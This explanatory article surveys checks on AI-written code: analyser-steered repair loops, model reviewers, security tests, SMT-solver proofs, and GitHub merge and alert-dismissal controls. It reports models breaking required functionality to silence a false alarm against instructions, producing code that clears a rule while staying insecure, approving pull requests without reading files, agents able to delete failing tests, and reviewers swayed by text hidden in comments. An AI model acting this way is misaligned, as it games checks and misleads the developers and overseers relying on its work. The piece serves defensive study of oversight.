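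On RiskyPy, in about 9% to 12% of the cases where a rule interrupted the model, the final program worked and no longer triggered the rule but was still insecure, possibly because of a different weakness. A team that relied on the analyser would have accepted these programs.

On BaxBench, the most damage came from a false alarm about the setting that lets applications accept outside connections. The task required these connections, and Lunghi and colleagues had told the models to ignore any recommendation that conflicted with the task, but the models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases. With Steering, the share of DeepSeek's applications that worked fell from 65.9% to 48.0%. The share that an exploit could break into also fell, from 32.1% to 22.2%, but this doesn't necessarily mean the code became more secure, because an exploit cannot reach an application that accepts no connections.

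Human programmers tend to ignore false alarms and leave working code alone, but a model may break the code to clear the warning. That tendency could be useful to a payment company. If a programmer asks for a query built by joining strings and Semgrep flags it, the model may well follow the warning instead of the request. It would be just as likely to do so if the request came from an instructor. However, nobody in these experiments asked for insecure code outright, and the models did not always change what was flagged. When another rule flagged web requests that many RiskyPy tasks called for, DeepSeek kept them in about half the cases.

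Given these results, a loop should run functional tests on every revision. One method in *Beyond Passing Tests* does this and rejects any version that fails. Lunghi and colleagues advise teams to send the model only alarms that have a clear, local fix and don't contradict the task. They also suggest letting the model contest an alarm by explaining why the task needs the flagged code. That would have saved the BaxBench applications, but it would also let the model defend a joined query because the user had asked for one. Someone else would therefore have to judge the explanation.

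## Which other checks can be run on the code, and who can overrule them?

A second language model could judge whether a task needs the code that an analyser has flagged, and look for flaws that no rule describes, such as a missing login check. Running security tests on the program, or checking it mathematically with formal verification, can find some of the remaining flaws. But none of these checks protects a project if the person who wants insecure code can ignore the result.

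### A second model as reviewer

A reviewing model needs the code, access to the surrounding project, and an instruction to look for security problems. Nobody has to write a rule for each weakness. If it is clear from the project that invoices are private, the model may detect that a page never checks whose invoice it is showing.

Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, tested three models on real flaws at Airbnb, where both work. Airbnb had already fixed the flaws, which were reported by outside researchers, hired testers and its own engineers. In one experiment, a model reviewed the *pull request* (a set of changes submitted for approval) that had introduced the flaw. In the other, it searched the project as it stood just before the fix. The researchers then used GPT-5.5 to judge whether acting on the model's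 findings would have largely removed the known flaw.

| Model | Found in the pull request (40 flaws) | Found in the project (49 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% | 61.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% | 71.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% | 36.7% |

There were so few flaws that many of these differences could be due to chance. The researchers treat only the gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on pull requests as established. GPT-5.5 also judged its own findings, which may have raised its score.

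The models missed flaws for different reasons. Opus 4.7 reviewed 12 of the 40 pull requests without opening any files, mostly when the change was small. Sonnet 4.6 noticed code that bypassed an authorisation check but described it as an unconventional approach. GPT-5.5 concluded from the same code that anyone could use it to act on behalf of any user. In three other cases, GPT-5.5 read a file that loaded YAML unsafely and reported nothing. Sonnet 4.6 reliably found that problem, and a static analyser could flag it with a simple rule.

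The experiment measured recall but not precision, because a finding that matches no known flaw may still be real. Other work suggests that false alarms are a serious problem. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that models often wrongly judge that correct code fails its requirements, and that more elaborate prompts can make this worse. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 reviewing agents unanimously agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a particular flaw, even though some of them had been assigned to argue against the finding. A single test then showed that the flaw did not exist.

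*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents can replace human reviewers, but it acknowledges that a model may miss the flaws that models of the same family tend to write. It also notes that a human reviewer who is unsure will usually say so, whereas a model may simply approve the change. As a remedy, it proposes that several independent agents, potentially built on different models, agree before a change is merged.

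### Tests that run the program

A security test needs a running copy of the program, an input that would expose the flaw, and a definition of the correct result. For the invoice page, a test could log in as one customer, request another customer's invoice, and pass only if the page refuses the request. Somebody still has to know that invoices are private, just as they would to write a static analysis rule. But the test doesn't depend on how the programmer wrote the page, so it still works after a complete rewrite.

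Tests check code only on the inputs they include. Some tools generate large numbers of unusual inputs, a technique called *fuzzing*, and others make errors easier to detect. AddressSanitizer, for example, is a compiler feature that reports when a C program reads or writes outside the memory it has reserved. Without it, a program with this error may appear to work normally.

As with static analysis, the wording of a request can't change the result of a test. But a user or an agent with permission to edit the tests can delete a failing one, so a team that relies on tests has to control who may change them.

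### Proving a property

*Formal verification* uses mathematics to establish whether a program has a stated property for every possible input. A type checker that accepts only `LiteralString` queries does this for one narrow property. An *SMT solver* is a more general tool that searches for values that make a formula true, and someone can give it a formula that describes a failure. Any values it finds are a counterexample. If it proves that none exist, the failure cannot happen under the formula's assumptions. The solver may also stop without an answer.

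Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, applied a solver called Z3 to code written by language models. They give this line of C as a typical flaw, found in code from all seven models they tested:

```c
int* buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

It reserves memory for `n` whole numbers of four bytes each. If the computer stores the product in 32 bits, a result of 2³² or more wraps around, and only the remainder after division by 2³² is left. The researchers' analyser, COBALT, first uses pattern matching to find such lines without a guard against large values of `n`. It then asks Z3 for a value that satisfies

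*(4 × n) mod 2³² < n*

One solution is *n* = 2³⁰ + 1. Four times this number is 2³² + 4, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 2³². The program therefore reserves four bytes, enough for one number, and then may try to store more than a billion numbers there. If the program first rejects every *n* above (2³² − 1) / 4, the formula has no solution.

The counterexample assumes 32-bit arithmetic. Most current computers use 64 bits for memory sizes, so the same value of *n* would produce a request for about 4.3 gigabytes without overflowing. The formula also allows any value of *n*, although the rest of the program might never pass a number above 100. Blain and Noiseux call these flaws "formally proven exploitable", but the solver proves only that the calculation can overflow under the stated assumptions.

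The formula also misses some overflows, and a proof, like a written rule, protects only against what someone has stated. If *n* is 3 × 2²⁹, the product wraps around to 2³¹, which is too small for the data but still larger than *n*. The solver can still find a failure in an unguarded line, but if a programmer added a faulty guard that let this value through, the solver could report that no failure exists.

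### What the solver found in 3,500 programs

Blain and Noiseux wrote 500 prompts, 100 in each of five areas where security flaws are common, and gave them to seven models. The prompts describe ordinary tasks, such as reading a list of numbers from a file. The last column of the table is calculated from the published counts of solver-backed findings. Pattern matching alone flagged the remaining programs.

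| Model | Flagged by COBALT | Counterexample from Z3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.4% | 33.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 60.6% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.4% | 29.4% |
| Mistral Large | 57.8% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.0% | 27.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.2% | 30.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.4% | 28.4% |
| Average | 55.8% | 30.1% |

The models differ less in the last column, where Claude Haiku 4.5 loses most of its apparent lead. The type of task mattered more than the model. COBALT flagged 87% of programs written for integer arithmetic tasks, 67% for memory allocation, 56% for input handling, 44% for authentication and 25% for cryptography.

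To check that the flaws were real, the researchers ran seven of the programs. Six failed as predicted. Four of these had memory errors in C, one exposed a password through a weak hash, and one allowed an SQL injection that returned every record in a test database. The seventh unpacked files in a risky way, but Python 3.12 blocked the attack. Because the researchers chose the seven cases themselves, the result doesn't give an error rate for the rest.

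Both researchers are founders of Cobalt AI, the firm behind COBALT, and the paper reports no independent review of its labels. They chose models partly for cost and left out the more capable versions, so even when the study appeared, its rates didn't describe the best models available.

The researchers also ran three smaller experiments on an earlier set of 250 programs, which five models had written for 50 prompts. One repeated the prompts with an instruction to follow security best practices and guard against integer overflow. The share of programs flagged fell from 64.8% to 60.8%, a difference of ten programs. Mistral Large improved by 12 percentage points, GPT-4o by 8 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 2, while Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed the same and Llama 3.3 70B got worse by 2. The results for memory allocation barely changed, even though the instruction mentioned integer overflow. The researchers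 suspect that most public C code omits the overflow check, so the models learned to treat unchecked allocations as normal.

In another experiment, they compared COBALT with standard tools. Semgrep and Bandit together flagged only 19 of the 250 programs. Z3 had produced counterexamples for 90, and six tools, including CodeQL and three analysers for C, missed 88 of them. Semgrep flagged the other two because they also contained a different risky function. (The paper gives a formula only for overflow, yet 22 of the 90 programs are in Python, whose ordinary whole numbers don't overflow, so it is unclear what Z3 proved about those.)

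A team that relies on general-purpose analysers could therefore miss a common mistake in C almost entirely. But the comparison favours COBALT, because COBALT had found the 90 programs used in it. The paper also goes too far in calling these overflows structurally undetectable by the other tools. A Semgrep rule could flag unguarded multiplications, much as COBALT's first step does. The rule would raise false alarms wherever *n* is always small, but so would COBALT if its analysis didn't include that limit.

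### Recognising a flaw after writing it

In their last experiment, Blain and Noiseux asked each model to review its own programs for vulnerabilities. A solver had confirmed flaws in all of these programs. One review timed out, and the models identified the program as vulnerable in 70 of the other 89 (78.7%).

| Model | Identified its own code as vulnerable |
|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 17 of 17 |
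| Llama 3.3 70B | 14 of 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14 of 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13 of 19 |
| GPT-4o | 12 of 18 |

Every program in the test was vulnerable, so a model that called all code vulnerable would have scored 100%. Mistral Large's perfect score could reflect either skill at finding vulnerabilities or a tendency to flag secure code too. Including an equal number of secure programs would have distinguished between these explanations. Their absence is important given the earlier evidence that models often reject correct code.

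If most of the detections are genuine, the models did not write these flaws for lack of knowledge, though they may not have noticed them while writing. The same model is likely to write the usual `malloc` line when asked for a function that reads numbers into an array, and to mention overflow when asked about vulnerabilities in that line.

More surprisingly, the security instruction did little to help the model apply this knowledge when writing code. Perhaps a finished line gives the model something specific to examine, whereas an instruction about overflow requires it to predict where one could occur. The experiment did not test this explanation, and the review question may simply encourage the model to report a problem.

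Asking for a review after the code is written may achieve more than adding another reminder beforehand. Solver-backed flaws affected 36% of the 250 programs. If every flaw the models detected in review were successfully repaired, that share would fall to about 8%. Actual repairs would probably do worse, since models sometimes break working code when they respond to a warning. The reviews would also raise an unknown number of false alarms.

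A separate review also helps when the user has asked for insecure code, because the reviewing model can receive the code and the project's rule without the message "join the strings, keep it simple". The request then no longer competes with the rule. The model would still read any comments in the code, and *The End of Code Review* warns that text hidden in a submission can influence a reviewing agent.

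### How much several checks catch together

Teams often combine checks so that one might catch what another misses. Munir, Quinzan and Roberts (2026), in *Hidden in the Comments*, measured how much this helps on web code from ten open-weight models, which mostly complied when text in the surrounding code called for something insecure. Bandit flagged 21.4% of the vulnerable programs, a taint analyser flagged 32.1%, and a small language model used as a judge flagged 71.0%. At least one of the three flagged 78.4%.

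If the checks missed programs independently, the combined figure would be

*1 − (0.786 × 0.679 × 0.290) = 84.5%*

Adding both static tools to the judge raised the share of insecure programs caught by about 7 percentage points, roughly half of what would be expected if the three checks missed programs independently. The checks therefore tended to miss the same programs. This is a reason to choose checks that work in different ways, such as an analyser and a test that runs the code, rather than rely on the number of checks.

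The percentages are uncertain because no person decided which programs were vulnerable. A program counted as vulnerable if any of five detectors found a weakness of at least medium severity, and the three checks under test were among the five. Flaws that all five missed do not appear in the figures. The programs that the three checks missed were flagged only by pattern rules or a search for stored passwords and keys, so some may be false alarms. When Munir and colleagues labeled the programs without using the checks under test, the combined share fell to 74.5%. The models that wrote the code were also small, with 3 to 13 billion weights, and larger models' mistakes may be easier or harder to detect.

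### Who can overrule a check

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, argues that developers should treat the model in an agent as untrusted and enforce limits outside it. Every action the limits cover should have to pass through the same control. The paper is about actions such as opening files and running commands, which the gate in Dhuri's experiment also restricted. Adding code to a product is an action too, and a gate can require certain checks to pass before anyone *merges* a pull request, or adds its changes to the main version.

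A gate of this kind enforces the result of a check but doesn't make the check more accurate. If CodeQL misses a joined query, a gate that depends on CodeQL lets the query through. The position paper notes that enforcing a policy does not show that the policy matches what people intended.

GitHub, a widely used site for hosting software projects, documents who can set aside its controls. Its own coding agent works on a project and submits the changes as a pull request. By default, GitHub runs CodeQL on the agent's code, searches it for passwords and keys, checks any new packages against a database of known problems, and has a second AI tool review the work. The agent tries to fix what these checks find before it finishes. According to GitHub's *Security validation for third-party coding agents* (2026), the automatic security checks now also cover other companies' agents on the site, including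 Claude and OpenAI Codex.

These checks are useful defaults, but on their own they don't guarantee that insecure code is blocked, because GitHub promises only that the agent will try to fix the problems they find. Project administrators can also turn off individual checks. GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent's validation tools* (2026) gives slow CodeQL scans as one reason to do so.

GitHub places firmer limits on what its agent may do with the finished code. The agent cannot approve or merge its own pull request, and the user who asked for the work cannot approve it either. If the project requires approval, a programmer who typed "join the strings" therefore needs a colleague to approve the result. A programmer who works alone and hasn't required approval can merge the code themselves.

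A project can require code to pass a check before it is merged, whether a person or a model wrote it. GitHub's *Code scanning merge protection* describes a rule that blocks a pull request if a required tool reports an alert of a chosen severity, is still running, or has not been set up. The last condition stops people from passing the check by removing the scanner. An organisation on GitHub's enterprise plan can set the rule centrally for its projects.

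The rule doesn't apply to some automated updates or to changes that GitHub merges in groups. It also considers an alert only if all the lines involved are part of the pull request. For example, a model might add a call to an older helper function that builds queries by joining strings. If the alert points to a line in the helper, the rule may not block the change.

### Dismissals and suppression comments

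People can also get blocked code through by dismissing the alert. According to GitHub's *Resolving code scanning alerts*, anyone with write access to a project can do this by default. They have to choose a reason but don't have to explain it, and the same code won't raise the alert again. The programmer who asked for the joined query may therefore be able to dismiss the alert that blocks it.

An organisation can stop programmers from dismissing alerts on their own by turning on GitHub's delegated dismissal. Programmers must then request each dismissal with a written explanation, and organisation owners, security managers or people with a suitable custom role decide whether to approve it. If they reject the request, the alert stays open, according to GitHub's *Delegated alert dismissal for code scanning and secret scanning* (2025). The alert's history and the organisation's audit log record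 the decision.

| Control on GitHub | Who can set it aside |
|---|---|
| Automatic CodeQL scan of an agent's work | Project administrators |
| An alert, under the default settings | Anyone with write access |
| An alert, with delegated dismissal | Organisation owners, security managers and people with a custom role |
| A merge rule set for one project | Project administrators and organisation owners |
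| A merge rule set for the whole organisation | The organisation |

Defra, the UK's environment department, uses a similar process. It tells its developers that dismissing an alert creates a request for approval, and that they must post a link to it with a brief explanation in a support channel.

A quicker kind of exception is a *suppression comment*, which a programmer writes in the code to tell the analyser to ignore an alert. GitHub offers an add-on that closes an alert when the flagged line has such a comment, according to documentation reproduced by Ecosyste.ms. The add-on records the dismissal as "won't fix" and reopens the alert if the analyser no longer reports it as suppressed. The documentation says to run the add-on only on a project's main version, so a model should not be able to clear an alert by adding a comment to a pull request that nobody has merged.

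GitHub sets the defaults and decides what its agent can never do, but it lets customers decide how to handle individual alerts, since they usually know better what the code is for. The sole owner of a project can therefore overrule nearly every check on it. These checks don't run on code that never goes through GitHub, such as a script someone copies straight from a chat onto a server.

Approval by a second person also has weaknesses. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists people among the weak points of any secure system, partly because an administrator may set the policy too loosely. GitHub's *Enabling delegated alert dismissal for code scanning* warns that the process can cause friction and advises organisations to have enough security managers available. If requests wait for days, managers may come under pressure to approve them without looking closely.

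### Admitting a teaching application

An exception process can deal with the instructor's problem where a rule inside the model cannot. Suppose a payment company also maintains a training application like WebGoat, in a separate project on GitHub. The company requires code to pass CodeQL before it can be merged into any project, and it has turned on delegated dismissal. An instructor asks a coding agent for a lesson that contains a login query built by joining strings.

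The agent's automatic CodeQL scan runs first. If it flags the query, the agent may repair it and ruin the lesson. The training project's administrator can turn off the agent's scan while leaving the company's merge rule in place. The agent then delivers the flawed query, and CodeQL flags it when the instructor submits the lesson.

The instructor asks to have the alert dismissed, explaining that the lesson needs the flaw, the application runs only on an isolated training network, and its database contains invented customers. A security manager can check these claims and approve the request. GitHub's *Code scanning adds a mitigated alert dismissal reason* (2026) introduced a category that fits this case, for vulnerabilities that remain in the code while something outside it, such as a network policy, reduces the risk. After approval, the instructor can merge the lesson, and the company has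 a record of the reason.

An employee could not use the same explanation to get a joined query into the payment software. A model might accept the claim that the query is for a class, but the security manager would see that the request concerns a payment product. The exception also applies only to the training project, so if someone copies the lesson into the payment software, a scan there can raise a new alert.

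The approval depends on facts that may change. If a colleague later puts the training application on the public internet, the dismissed alert won't reappear by itself. The company could set a date to review the exception and use a separate control to keep the application off public servers.

The exception process also covers only flaws that the scan detects. A lesson about a missing ownership check would probably raise no alert, so the instructor could merge it without asking for an exception. An employee who deliberately left the same check out of the payment software wouldn't need one either, and only a test or an attentive reviewer would be likely to stop the change.
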